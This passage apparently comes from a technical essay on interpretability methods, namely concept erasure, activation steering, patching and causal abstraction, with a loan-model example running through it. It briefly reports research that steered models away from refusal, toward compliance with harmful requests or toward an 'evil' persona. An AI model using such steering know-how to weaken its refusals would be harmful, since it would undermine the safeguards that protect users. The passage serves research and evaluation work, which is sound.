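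LEACE would do less damage. Suppose self-employed applicants have an average activation of (3, 1), other applicants average (1, 1), and the groups are equally large. LEACE then moves our applicant to the overall average, (2, 1), where the income reading is 2.0, and the applicant still loses the loan. LEACE can't leave the reading at 2.6, because it guarantees that every linear reading has the same average in both groups, and the average income readings were 2.6 and 1.4. If two groups differ in income, erasing the difference between the groups also erases a difference in income.

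In *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) proved that a probe trained to detect a concept can also use features of the main task, even when the concept has its own coordinates in the activation and those coordinates alone predict it perfectly. This happens when the probe maximises the gap between the classes and the task features help to separate the cases nearest the boundary. INLP then removes a direction that mixes the concept with the task.

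To test this, Kumar and colleagues trained classifiers that did not use the concept, so a correct erasure should not have affected them. One classifier predicted whether a sentence contradicted another, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "never". Whenever negation and contradiction were correlated in the data given to INLP, repeated erasure eventually reduced the classifier's accuracy to chance. Amnesic probing would have wrongly indicated that the classifier depended on negation.

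Stopping INLP early didn't solve the problem. In an artificial task, a classifier had to detect number words, and the concept to be erased was sentence length. The two labels agreed in 80% of cases. When INLP stopped as accuracy began to fall, changing a sentence's length moved the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 percentage points. This was more than before the erasure, so INLP had made the classifier more dependent on sentence length.

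The controls in amnesic probing do little to rule out this problem. One removes random directions, but these seldom line up with the features a task needs, while a probe trained on correlated data can put weight on those features. The other gives the concept's labels back to the model, which may restore accuracy because the labels help to predict the answer, whether or not the original model used them.

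LEACE avoids the trained probe, but He and colleagues proved that correlation still forces a trade-off. Suppose 80% of self-employed applicants have high incomes, compared with 20% of other applicants. A linear score of 1 for high income and 0 for low income averages 0.8 in the first group and 0.2 in the second. To make these averages equal while preserving the gap between high and low incomes, an eraser could subtract 0.3 from the first group and add 0.3 to the second:

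| Applicant | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Self-employed, high income | 1 | 0.7 |
| Self-employed, low income | 0 | −0.3 |
| Other, high income | 1 | 1.3 |
| Other, low income | 0 | 0.3 |

Both groups now average 0.5. But among applicants with high incomes, you can now tell from the score who is self-employed, which you couldn't before. The gap between a self-employed applicant with a high income and an applicant with a low income who is not self-employed has shrunk from 1 to 0.4. Whenever a concept and a task label are associated, a linear eraser must either destroy the linear signal for the task or leave the concept readable among cases with the same label, even if the eraser is designed to preserve the task signal.

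He and colleagues were studying the privacy of medical images, where the association can be very strong. In their chest X-rays, 88% of images with a chest tube also showed a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of images without one. After LEACE, classifiers could still detect the tube among images with the same diagnosis. LEACE also made linear classifiers of the diagnosis less accurate. Their alternative method erases only the tube-related differences within each diagnosis group, and it recovered most of the lost accuracy. Someone using this method on a loan model would have to choose a variable to hold fixed, such as income, and the concept would remain partly readable through that variable.

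Choosing better data can reduce this problem. Joshi and colleagues point out that a method cannot identify two concepts separately if they always vary together in the data. A researcher using synthetic loan applications can make employment and income independent before fitting the eraser. The equal-averages requirement then no longer forces a change in income, although the directions for employment and income may still overlap for other reasons.

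Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, argue that the worst of these failures belong to removal, and that they are a poor reason to give up on editing activations. They scored each edit on completeness, C, which is how thoroughly it changes the target property, and selectivity, S, which is how little it changes other properties. Separately trained probes judged both, and the overall score was

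reliability = 2CS / (C + S)

Their test used sentences such as "the boy with the keys [blank] the door", in which BERT had to fill the blank with "lock" or "locks". Each intervention was meant to alter or remove the information about whether the subject, "boy", was singular or plural, while leaving the same information about "keys" intact. They measured the effects with probes trained on data in which the two properties were independent. Every method traded completeness against selectivity, and none was reliable at all layers. But changing singular to plural was more reliable at every layer than removing the distinction.

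Canby and colleagues tested INLP and one other removal method, but not LEACE, and only on two grammatical properties in one small model. There is still good reason to expect the result to hold more widely, because removal, like zero ablation, can push a model into states it would never reach on real text, whereas changing an applicant's debt from high to low gives it an ordinary case.

### Checking erasure against edited text

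The disputes about collateral damage would be easier to settle if researchers knew the true effect of each concept. One way to measure it is to change the concept in the text itself and run the model again:

concept effect = f(edited text) − f(original text)

where f is the model's output. Abraham, D'Oosterlink and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, built a benchmark this way from 2,299 restaurant reviews. They paid people to rewrite each review so that one aspect changed and everything else stayed the same. The aspects were food, service, ambiance and noise, and each could be positive, negative or not mentioned. In 99% of the edits, a majority of five other readers agreed that the aspect had changed as intended. The result was a set of 15,089 texts.

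They then trained models to predict a review's star rating and used explanation methods to estimate the effect of each edit. Changing the food from bad to good raised BERT's predicted rating by 1.9 stars on average, and changing the noise from bad to good raised it by 0.75.

A simple baseline did best overall. It used a different review that already had the aspect ratings the edited review should have, and took the difference between the model's outputs on that review and the original. INLP, which edits the model's activations, matched the baseline on the direction of the effects but not on their size. The baseline had more information, because it was given the change to estimate and used predicted ratings for every aspect. INLP had neither, and it can only estimate the effect of removing an aspect.

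Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, object that human edits only approximate the true effect, because a person who edits one detail may leave others unchanged that would have changed with it. They instead wrote explicit rules for how concepts influence one another and had GPT-4o turn each set of concept values into a text. To change a concept, they applied the rules again and had GPT-4o write a new text with the same narrative template and the same background details about the writer. They made datasets about disease, workplace violence and job applications.

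The best method was again a form of matching, this time based on a model trained for the same prediction task. Toker and colleagues tested LEACE only on the disease data, because removing a symptom clearly means that the patient doesn't have it, while removing someone's age or education has no equivalent meaning. On those data, LEACE had an average error of 0.65, compared with 0.36 for the best matching method. When the task was to say which of two changes had the larger effect on an output, LEACE was right 46% of the time and matching 75%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

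The LEACE figures cover only models with open weights, so the comparison is inexact. LEACE is also at a disadvantage if changing one concept is supposed to change others, because it removes only the concept it was fitted to. But neither point makes its estimates more useful as measures of these effects.

The choice of benchmark can reverse the ranking of methods. Asking a language model to rewrite the text worked better than matching when tested on CEBaB, but worse when tested on LIBERTy. Toker and colleagues suggest that language models are good at imitating how people edit short texts, which CEBaB rewards. The two benchmarks also correspond to different questions about a loan. Changing only the income on an application measures how the model responds to the stated income. Writing a new application for someone who had always earned more might also change the loan amount and the credit score,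 and the model would then be responding to all three changes. The first comparison is usually more relevant to explaining why a model denied the application it received, and a lender can often make it by editing a single line.

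## What does steering a model show?

Ablation and erasure take something out of a model's activations. Steering adds something, and the researcher watches whether the output moves as expected. The most common recipe is a difference of means. It starts with two sets of inputs, such as loan applications with low debt and the same applications with high debt, and subtracts their average activations at one layer:

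v = average of h over the low-debt set − average of h over the high-debt set

The researcher then runs the model on some application and adds a multiple of v to its activation h:

h′ = h + αv

The strength α sets how far the activation moves along v, and a negative α moves it in the opposite direction. If v keeps its original length, α = 1 moves the average high-debt activation onto the average low-debt one. Many researchers rescale v, and α is then hard to interpret unless they compare it with the natural range, the values that unedited inputs produce along v.

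Without that comparison, steering can mislead even in a very simple model. Suppose the margin between approval and denial rises by 0.1 for every unit along the debt direction, and real applications lie between −2 and 2. The largest natural difference in debt then changes the margin by 0.4, which matters only in close cases. Adding 50 units raises the margin by 5, so the model approves nearly everyone, even though debt explains very few of its ordinary decisions. Something similar may explain the mortgage result, in which adding a race direction reversed many approvals although names alone barely changed approval rates.

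### From a push to a claim about use

*Line of Sight* (2025), a study of models that process both images and text, makes the usual argument that a probe alone can't show that a model uses a direction, and that one must also show that the direction affects the output. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) used steering for the same reason, after finding directions for relations such as "above" and "below".

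A push along a direction that every later layer ignores would not change the output, so a change in output is evidence that the model responds to that direction. Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) report a clear example in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*. When they asked Gemma 2 2B for JSON, a data format, it always wrapped the answer in code-formatting marks. Adding one direction at layers 20 to 25 stopped this on every query, though the push was only 0.6% of the activation's size. None of 100 random directions had any effect.

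The steering direction was the difference between the output weights of the two tokens that open the two formats. Adding it near the end of a 26-layer network raises one token's logit relative to the other's almost by construction. The intervention therefore controls the format very well, but it is weak evidence about how the model chose the format without steering.

Results from the same model show that a concept can be perfectly readable and still be hard to steer with. From layer 5 onwards, a probe could separate questions about real things from questions about invented ones, such as the capital of "Norlandia", without error. Steering along the difference of means made the model decline fewer questions about invented things, when it should have made it decline more. Steering along a second direction, built from the output weights of cautious opening words, cut made-up answers from about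 70% to 40%. Both directions separated real from invented almost perfectly, yet they were nearly perpendicular to each other. This concept therefore has no single direction, and a failure to steer with one candidate is only weak evidence about the others.

Probes steer models poorly partly because they use directions with little influence on later layers. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted probes to the directions with the most influence. Steering improved substantially, while the probes' median accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%.

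In Walsh and Barkett's wager experiment, the difference between settled and paper outcomes was readable inside the model, but steering along it did not control the model's bets. Their pushes ranged from −50 to 150. On the prompts that asked for a decision, settled and paper versions differed by an average of 137 along the same direction. If both figures use the same units, the strongest push was about as large as the natural difference, and it still left the median bet unchanged.

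Walsh and Barkett also argue that the push wasn't simply too weak, because −50 and +50 didn't have opposite effects (both raised the average bet slightly). That does not seem to follow, since a push too weak to matter would leave only noise at both ends. Their better evidence comes from comparing matched prompts without steering, where a bigger natural difference along the direction did not go with a bigger difference in the bet (the correlation was just 0.07).

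### Pushing a feature past its natural range

Che and Li (2026), in *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, separate four claims that steering studies tend to run together:

| Claim | What it says about a debt feature | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Association | It tracks debt | It separates high from low debt on new applications |
| Control | Changing it changes decisions | Setting it to a known value has the predicted effect, with that value compared to the natural range |
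| Sufficiency | Its natural values can produce the decision | Copying in a high-debt applicant's value reproduces the effect of high debt |
| Use | The model's own decisions depend on it | Taking the natural value away, or restoring it after an earlier edit, changes the decision |

The main test case is *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), which found SAE features in Gemma 2 2B that respond to whether the model recognises a name. One is active mostly on the last token of unfamiliar names. Adding its direction at about twice the size of the residual stream made the chat version of the model decline nearly every question about unfamiliar players, films, songs and cities. Altering the model's weights so that no component could write along this direction made it decline far fewer questions. This second result is better evidence than the steering that the model uses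 the direction, although the change affects every layer and token at once.

Che and Li repeated the steering on 400 questions about unfamiliar names. The share that the model declined rose from 33% to 79%. They then took 400 new questions and set the feature to a chosen value at one token only, the last token of the name:

| Value of the feature | Questions declined |
|---|---|
| Unedited (median 4.8, maximum 31.7) | 37.0% |
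| 15.5, near the top of the natural range | 38.5% |
| 117.8, the value that the published steering reaches | 49.0% |

Che and Li set the natural value at the 95th percentile of the feature's unedited values, which is higher than a typical question would produce. Steering to that value added 1.5 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −1.2 to 4.2, so it may have had no effect. Steering to the extreme value added 12 points. The 1.5 points can't be fairly compared with the original jump of 46, because the published steering also edited the tokens after the name.

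They suggest that very large edits may act through computations that natural variation never activates. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) showed that such dormant pathways can exist, but these figures can be explained without one. The natural edit raised the feature by about 11 from its median, and the extreme edit raised it by about 112. The extreme edit was therefore roughly ten times as large and had eight times the effect, which a straight line would fit well. The feature may have a small effect per unit and a narrow natural range, like debt in the toy model. Either way, its ordinary values do little to explain why the model declines a question.

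A second test used two names for the same thing, such as "Battlefield Play4Free" and "BFP4F". Accuracy was 11.2 points higher when questions used the common name than when they used the rare one. Copying the whole activation at the name's last token from the common-name run into the rare-name run recovered 10.6 of those points. Copying only the value of the feature for familiar names lowered accuracy by 0.2 points. The activation at that token therefore contained the information that helped, but this feature did not account for the gain. As a positive control, Che and Li took a separate direction, associated with refusing instructions, and set it to the value it naturally has when the model refuses. Refusals rose by 29 points, so an edit of natural size can change behavior when it targets the right representation.

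Oversized pushes also appear in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026). Shih, Winnicki and Darve gave models ten worked examples of a word task with the answers shuffled, and used steering to restore the task. A Qwen model had to put verbs into the past tense, and a Llama model had to translate English into Spanish. As a reference, they used the gain from copying in the final-token activations of a run with correct examples, at the steering layer and every later layer.

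| | Qwen | Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the steering vector, relative to the natural change | 77 times | 26 times |
| Share of the reference gain at full size | 54% | 82% |
| Share of the reference gain at natural size | 0.7% | 1.7% |

In Llama, the large vector's effect was at least specific to its direction, since four other directions of the same size had little or no benefit. In Qwen, three other directions built from tasks or examples did slightly better than the intended one. Shih and colleagues chose one task and layer per model because steering worked well there, so the results describe how some successful steering works, but not how common it is.

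Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026), in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective*, proved that, under common assumptions about how a network is initialized and trained, a steered activation almost surely matches no activation that any prompt could produce. Prompts can be listed one by one, while activations vary continuously, so even a tiny push will almost always miss every activation that a prompt produces. Because the theorem concerns only exact matches, it doesn't distinguish a harmless nudge from a push 77 times too large. The path of the push matters as well as its size. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) found that moving in a straight line produced outputs unlike the model's ordinary ones, while following the curved surface on which natural activations lie kept the outputs close to normal.

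### Installation, removal and rescue

To test sufficiency and use, Che and Li work with pairs of inputs. In a loan version, c₁ would be a high-debt application and c₀ a matched low-debt one, and Y would be the denial rate. Write Z₁ and Z₀ for the debt feature's natural values on the two, and Y(c, Z) for the outcome on application c with the feature set to Z. The natural contrast is the average difference without any edit:

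Δ = Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y(c₀, Z₀)

Installation copies the high-debt value into the low-debt application, and removal copies the low-debt value into the high-debt one. Both are interchange interventions, and both count as a fraction of the natural contrast:

installation = [Y(c₀, Z₁) − Y(c₀, Z₀)] / Δ

removal = [Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y(c₁, Z₀)] / Δ

A third test, downstream rescue, starts with an edit at an earlier layer that changes both the feature and the outcome. The researcher leaves this edit in place, restores the feature to its natural value at a later layer, and measures how much of the damage disappears:

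rescue = (Y after restoring − Y after the earlier edit) / (Y(c₁, Z₁) − Y after the earlier edit)

Installing a feature tests whether it is sufficient to change the model's decision. To measure whether the model uses the feature, Che and Li take the larger of the removal and rescue effects, because either test alone can miss a feature that the model depends on.

The test of Llama 3.1 8B used a difference-of-means direction between familiar and unfamiliar names. Out of 400 matched questions of each kind, the model declined 120 about familiar names and 299 about unfamiliar ones, a difference of 179. After the direction was installed, the model declined 280 of the familiar questions, an increase of 160, or 0.89 of that difference. After the direction was removed, it still declined 287 of the unfamiliar questions, a decrease of 12, or 0.07 of the difference. The earlier edit reduced the number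 of unfamiliar questions declined from 299 to 249, and restoring the direction raised it to 262, which reversed 13/50, or 0.26, of the reduction.

| Representation | Installation | Removal | Rescue |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAE feature for unfamiliar names, Gemma | 0.12 | 0.07 | – |
| SAE feature for familiar names, Gemma | 0.05 | 0.20 | – |
| Familiar–unfamiliar direction, Gemma | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.09 |
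| Familiar–unfamiliar direction, Llama | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.26 |
| 147 features for subject–verb agreement, Pythia-70M | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

The published features account for little of the difference, though with only 148 pairs the estimates are imprecise. The interval for the 0.12 estimate runs from −0.10 to 0.34, so the feature for unfamiliar names could account for none of the difference or about a third of it. The data rule out the possibility that the feature's value at this token accounts for most of the difference.

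Steering worked for the agreement features, which help a small model choose "is" after "The nurse" and "are" after "The nurses". Installing or removing their values moved the model's preference almost all the way from one verb to the other, on nouns that nobody had used to find the features. Random sets of the same number of features, active about as often, moved the preference less than a tenth as much.

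The agreement and familiarity tests are too different to establish that grammar has clean features and familiarity does not. The agreement sentences differ only in whether the subject is singular or plural, but the familiarity pairs contain two different names, which differ in much besides familiarity. The agreement test also edited 147 features at six layers, while the familiarity tests edited a single feature or direction at one layer. Debt in a mortgage application would fall between the two. A researcher can change one figure and keep everything else fixed, but the model may combine that figure with several others.

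### How a feature can suffice without being needed

*How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains why copying a value into a model and taking it out can give very different results. Suppose a loan model has two internal warnings about debt, both on for a high-debt applicant and off for a low-debt one.

| The model's rule | Install one warning in the low-debt application | Remove one warning from the high-debt application |
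|---|---|---|
| Deny if either warning is on | Denied | Still denied |
| Deny only if both warnings are on | Still approved | Approved |

Under the first rule, either warning is sufficient on its own, so neither is necessary, whereas the second rule requires both. Llama's results, with high installation and low removal, look like the first rule, and Gemma's look like the second.

The rescue results contradict this reading for Llama. If either of two signals were enough for refusal, restoring one after the earlier edit should have brought back most of the lost refusals, but it brought back about a quarter. Llama declined fewer questions about unfamiliar names after the restoration (262) than questions about familiar names after installation (280), although the direction had its natural value for unfamiliar names in both cases. The earlier edit must have changed something else that affected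 refusals. Gemma's results fit better, since restoring one of several required signals should bring back few refusals, and its rescue was 0.09.

Che and Li mention that later components may compensate, as in the hydra effect, which could also explain the low removal and rescue figures. The task itself may be another reason. Marking a familiar name as unfamiliar may stop the model from retrieving facts it has, but the reverse change cannot supply facts it lacks. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues found that their unfamiliar-name direction disrupted the attention heads that retrieve such facts. This would explain the gap in Llama, but Gemma should then show the same gap, and its results are the reverse.

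In lending, installation can show that a high debt value would be enough to get an otherwise good application denied. An applicant who asks whether debt made a difference to their own denial needs the removal result, and for Llama the installation result would have been a very poor guide to it.

### Two ways to write the same value

Both tests require the researcher to give a feature a new value, and there is more than one way to do that. An SAE uses one set of weights to read a feature's strength from an activation and another set, the feature's direction, to write it back. These can differ, so adding one unit of the direction may not raise the reading by one unit. For Gemma's unfamiliar-name feature, it raised the reading by only about 0.28, so Che and Li had to add roughly 3.5 units of the direction for each one-unit increase they wanted in the reading.

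Suppose an activation has two numbers, (x, y), and starts at (0, 0). The SAE computes its debt reading as x + y, while the later layers compute the margin as 4 − 3x. A researcher who wants a debt reading of 2 could add either (2, 0) or (1, 1). Both edits produce that reading, but the first gives a margin of −2 and the loan is denied, while the second gives a margin of 1 and the loan is approved. The decisions differ because the later layers compute the margin from the activation, not from the SAE's reading.

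Che and Li had this problem with the agreement features. One method added the features' directions in proportion to the requested changes. The other searched for an edit that made the SAE's readings match the request almost exactly. The second was far more accurate as measured by the SAE, with installation errors below one in a million, against about 0.2 for the first. But it scored lower on installation (0.80 against 0.95) and rescue (0.56 against 0.88), and about the same on removal (0.98 against 0.95). So a result such as "installing debt reproduced 80% of the effect" depends on both the feature and the method used to write it, and part of the missing 20% may be due to the method.

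### What the push changes downstream

Tracing how steering affects the rest of the network can also help explain what its effect means. Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha (2026), in *What Drives Representation Steering?*, traced how steering towards or away from refusal spreads through Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. About 10% of the connections after the steering layer were enough to reproduce 85% of the effect, so steering was not just disrupting the network at large. Most of the effect that passed through attention came from the content that heads copy between tokens. Holding fixed which tokens each head drew on weakened steering by only 8.8% on average, while holding the copied content fixed weakened it by 64%.

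Cheng and colleagues also compared steering vectors obtained in different ways. The vectors pointed in fairly different directions, with cosine similarities of 0.10 to 0.42, but acted through largely the same connections. Several different vectors can therefore control the same behavior, so a vector that works is not necessarily the direction the model normally uses. The researchers found the shared connections by comparing steered runs with unsteered ones, which shows how the effect of steering travels through the model but not whether ordinary refusals depend on the same connections.

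Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, offer a more abstract account. They treat a model's output as if it reflected a degree of belief in some concept, such as a personality it should adopt:

log odds of the concept = starting log odds + evidence in the prompt

One account holds that examples in the prompt add evidence, while steering changes the starting odds. When this account was fitted to Llama-3.1-8B's answers on five sets of personality questions, its predictions for steering strengths left out of the fit had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual answers.

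The account predicts sudden flips, because probability is an S-shaped function of log odds. In the loan example, if the log odds of approval start at −4 and each unit of steering adds 2, the probability of approval rises from 2% to 12%, then 50%, then 88%. A researcher who reports only one strength could make the same direction look weak or decisive, depending on the strength chosen. If the account holds for lending, steering would also be more like changing the model's general leaning towards approval than changing the evidence it had taken from this application. However, the account has only been shown to fit the model's outputs, which does not establish that the model computes anything like these odds.

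Shih and colleagues devised a way to test whether an edit pushes a model towards an answer or changes a value that the model then uses. They trained models to follow a sequence of moves between eight states and write down each state along the way. Part of each state was a yes-or-no value that depended on the order of the moves. They edited the activation at the token for this value so that it encoded the opposite, without changing the written token. If later layers used the value, the model should apply the next move to the edited state. It did so 80% of the time in one version of the task and 91% in the other, compared with about 2% after random edits of the same kind. When they changed the next move, the result changed to match.

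Ordinary steering on the first version seemed similarly successful, producing the desired next state 64% of the time, even though no more than about 13% of the steering vector, by squared length, lay in the part of the activation that held the value. *From Weights to Activations* (2026) defends steering as a way to adapt models but warns of this gap between changing behavior and explaining the reasoning behind it.

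A lender could use the same idea to test an edit meant to raise a model's internal value for income. The lender would apply the edit to applications with different loan amounts and compare the results with those from changing the income line in the text. If the model weighs income against the size of the loan, the edit should help some applicants much more than others, in the same pattern as the change in the text. An edit that adds the same amount to every applicant's margin for approval only pushes the model towards approval, even if it is labelled as a change to income.

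## Can an intervention work without finding what the model uses?

Suppose a researcher edits a direction labelled "debt" in a loan model, and the model changes its decision just as it would for an applicant with less debt. The model may still not use that direction when it processes real applications. The edit may have created the effect by sending the computation along a route that it never takes on a real application. Several incompatible accounts of the model may also predict the same result, in which case the successful edit supports none of them over the others.

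### An edit that opens a silent pathway

An interchange intervention can copy a whole activation from one run into another, or only the part that lies along one direction. If v is a direction of length 1, copying from the source activation s into the base activation h gives

h′ = h + (v·s − v·h) v

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* how activation patching can mislead, even though it looks safer than steering because the copied value comes from a real input.

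Take an activation with two numbers, (a, b). The number a is 1 for applicants with low debt and −1 for applicants with high debt, but no later layer reads it. The number b raises the margin for approval, but it is 0 on every real application. Now copy from a low-debt application, (1, 0), into a high-debt one, (−1, 0), along v = (1, 1)/√2:

v·(1, 0) − v·(−1, 0) = 1/√2 + 1/√2 = √2

new activation = (−1, 0) + √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1)

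Since b is now 1, the margin rises, as it would if the model were responding to the low debt. Copying a alone has no effect, because later computation doesn't use it. Copying b alone has no effect either, because it is 0 in both runs. Copying the whole activation therefore doesn't change the margin. Copying along the diagonal direction does, but only because it turns a difference in a into a change in b. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion.

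An automatic search can find the diagonal, though few people would pick it by hand. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains a direction so that copying along it produces the outputs the researcher wants, and the diagonal, (1, 1)/√2, meets that goal perfectly.

Makelov and colleagues found a real case in GPT-2 small, when it completes sentences about Mary and John with the right name. Earlier research had shown that certain attention heads pass on whether the repeated name came first or second, and that the feed-forward step at layer 8 contributes little. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to search for a direction carrying this position signal in two places at layer 8, inside the feed-forward step and in the residual stream. They then removed from each direction the part that later computation cannot read. Inside the feed-forward step this part is easy to identify, because a matrix shrinks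 3,072 numbers to 768, discarding at least 2,304 dimensions. For the residual stream they had to approximate it, using what three important attention heads read.

The table gives the average reduction in the right name's margin over the wrong one. A reduction above 100% means the wrong name scores higher on average.

| What they copied | Inside the feed-forward step | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
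| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its unreadable part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

Inside the feed-forward step, most of the direction's effect depended on the unreadable part, and copying the whole activation slightly helped the correct name. The residual-stream direction kept nearly all its effect without its unreadable part. Makelov and colleagues therefore recommend searching in the residual stream, because everything earlier layers contribute at that token has to pass through it. They also replaced the feed-forward weights with random numbers and found a direction with an even stronger effect, so such directions can exist even if the layer has learned nothing relevant.

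The same problem affects research on where models store facts. In the larger GPT-2 XL, copying along one direction could change the model's answer for the Eiffel Tower's city from Paris to Rome, but the effect vanished when the unreadable part of that direction was removed. Makelov and colleagues proved that for each such copy, a small edit to the layer's weights has the same effect, and researchers use this kind of edit to rewrite facts. A successful rewrite is therefore poor evidence that the layer stored the fact.

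### The dispute over the word "illusion"

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) regard these results as a normal consequence of how networks spread information over many units. They argue that genuine representations usually have an unreadable part too, so losing the effect when that part is removed does not prove that a direction is false.

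Their counterexample is a small network from the original paper. It turns an input x into three numbers, (x, 0, x), and computes

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

The third number carries the signal. Copying it from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1 changes the output from 1 to 5. When Wu and colleagues remove the unreadable part of this direction, the output rises only to 1.8, a fifth of the full change, so the test would reject a direction that both sides consider genuine.

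That figure depends on whether the remaining vector, (0, 0.4, 0.2), is rescaled to length 1. Wu and colleagues use it at its original length. Makelov and colleagues define the test as copying along the line through the vector, which requires rescaling it. Wu and colleagues expect rescaling to increase the shortfall, but with the rescaled vector the formula above gives (1, 1.6, 1.8), and the output is 2 × 1.6 + 1.8 = 5, the full change.

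With rescaling, the genuine direction passes the test, but so does the illusory direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, so the test does not distinguish them. Without rescaling, the illusory direction keeps two fifths of its effect, more than the genuine one. The network has a single output, so only one line is readable, and every direction that affects the output reduces to that line. The test is more informative in GPT-2, where 768 dimensions remain readable.

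There is also a disagreement about how to divide a network into parts. If p = h₁ + h₂ and q = h₁ − h₂, the same network computes

output = p − q + h₃ = x − x + x

On this description, p carries a real copy of the input, q always cancels it, and editing p alone breaks the cancellation. Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction between genuine and illusory directions is artificial in such a small network. They think cancellation is the less likely explanation in real models, because it would have to be almost exact and occur in a great many layers.

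Wu and colleagues also consider the GPT-2 evidence weak, since the feed-forward direction changed only 4.2% of answers. They point out that a fall in the right name's probability from 0.505 to 0.5025 would count as a reduction of about 50%. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components usually share such a job, so three components with this effect would together change the answer. Wu and colleagues also criticise the experiments on facts for training each direction on a single pair of facts, which makes it more likely that the result works only for that pair.

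Atticus Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the conference version of the original paper. In the conference version, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) keep the word "illusion" but say that the effect appears strongest when the search overfits a small dataset. The dispute matters less for explaining a particular denial, because the pathway's net contribution to the original margin was zero whether the pathway was inactive or two signals cancelled.

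### States that no input produces

The activation (0, 1) in the debt example never occurs on a real application. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* shows why interventions often produce such activations. Suppose the natural activations fill a circle of radius 1 around zero. Taking the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle because it is 1.41 from the centre. The same can happen with almost any shape except a box aligned with the coordinates. In lending, if large loans occur only with high incomes, copying a large-loan value into a low-income application creates a combination the model has never processed, even if each feature stays within its natural range.

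The paper compared natural and edited activations for three methods: moving activations along a difference of means, replacing them with an SAE's reconstruction, and interchanging them along directions found by a version of DAS. For all three, the edited activations differed from the natural ones by more than natural activations differ among themselves. The comparison did not show whether these differences were harmful.

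The changes an edit makes can be harmless if they don't affect later layers, or if those layers depend only on whether a value is positive or negative. The harmful cases came from networks built to produce them, in which edits activated hidden pathways while producing the expected output, or changed behavior in ways the test didn't reveal. Whether an edit is harmful also depends on the claim being tested. If two changes cancel before the output, they don't undermine a claim about the output, but they may make a claim about the layers in between wrong.

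The paper adds a penalty that keeps edited activations close to natural ones, as a partial remedy. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the penalty reduced the divergence without lowering the accuracy of the interventions, and in artificial tasks it helped them work on unfamiliar inputs. But an edited activation can be close to natural ones and still affect the output through the wrong pathway.

Mishra and colleagues proved that a steered activation almost surely matches no prompt's activation, and they tested this on three small models. They used an algorithm that recovers a prompt from its activations by trying every token in the vocabulary, one position at a time. The algorithm recovered the prompts from unsteered activations. When they steered the models towards compliance with harmful requests, or towards an "evil" personality, it failed at the first token on every prompt. When they made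 it choose the nearest token anyway, it mostly rebuilt the original prompt, which produced unsteered answers.

This search covers only prompts of the same length as the original, so Mishra and colleagues also put up to 64 examples of compliance before a request. With many examples the models often complied, but their activations moved further from the steered activations. Mishra and colleagues infer that the examples and the steering work differently. This is weak evidence, because adding 64 examples changes the activations for many reasons besides compliance.

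These tests support the conclusion that a behavior produced by steering may not be available through any prompt. If steering reverses a denial, that does not show that any change to the application would have reversed it in the same way. The tests also do not show whether the unreachable states were harmful, meaning that they activated unusual pathways.

### Testing a whole algorithm

Researchers can ask more of an explanation than one successful edit. Causal abstraction, a framework that Geiger and colleagues developed for neural networks, tests whether a network behaves like a proposed algorithm when both undergo matching interventions. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, describe the test for an algorithm with one intermediate variable V:

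V = f(x), output = g(x, V)

1. Choose an alignment map, a reversible function that rewrites the activation in new coordinates, and let one coordinate stand for V.
2. Choose two inputs, a base and a source.
3. In the algorithm, compute V from the source, then finish the calculation for the base with that value.
4. In the network, copy the chosen coordinate from the source run into the base run, convert the result back into an ordinary activation, and finish the run.
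5. Compare the two outputs.

The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if their outputs agree for every pair of inputs. In practice, researchers report the share of pairs for which the outputs agree, called interchange intervention accuracy.

Suppose the proposed algorithm approves a loan if it is at most four times the applicant's income and the applicant's credit score is at least 600. The variable V records whether the loan passes the income test. The base applicant fails this test but has a score of 700, and the source applicant passes it but has a score of 550, so both are denied. If V takes its value from the source applicant, the algorithm approves the base applicant, and the network must do the same. An edit that copied only the source's decision would fail because it would produce a denial.

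This is why Wu and colleagues object to the experiments on facts, where an intervention could succeed by copying the source's answer. By their measure, the residual-stream direction for name position in GPT-2 scored about 70% and the feed-forward direction 4%. They interpret the feed-forward score as a failure to find any relevant structure.

Even a perfect score may not single out one algorithm. In 2025, Sutter and others proved that if the alignment map can be any reversible non-linear function, almost any algorithm can fit almost any network. Intuitively, this is because an activation usually contains enough information to identify the whole input. A flexible enough map can therefore perform the computation that the researcher attributes to the network, by recovering the input, computing whatever variable the algorithm needs, and producing an edited activation that gives the required output.

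The usual remedy is to restrict the map to rotations, or to reversible linear functions, which can also stretch and skew the coordinates. This relies on the linear representation hypothesis, but there is growing evidence that networks store some information non-linearly, so a strict limit could rule out a correct account. Wu and colleagues also require training the map on many examples and testing it on separate ones. This guards against memorised answers, but not against a spurious pathway that works on all the examples.

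### Parasite features

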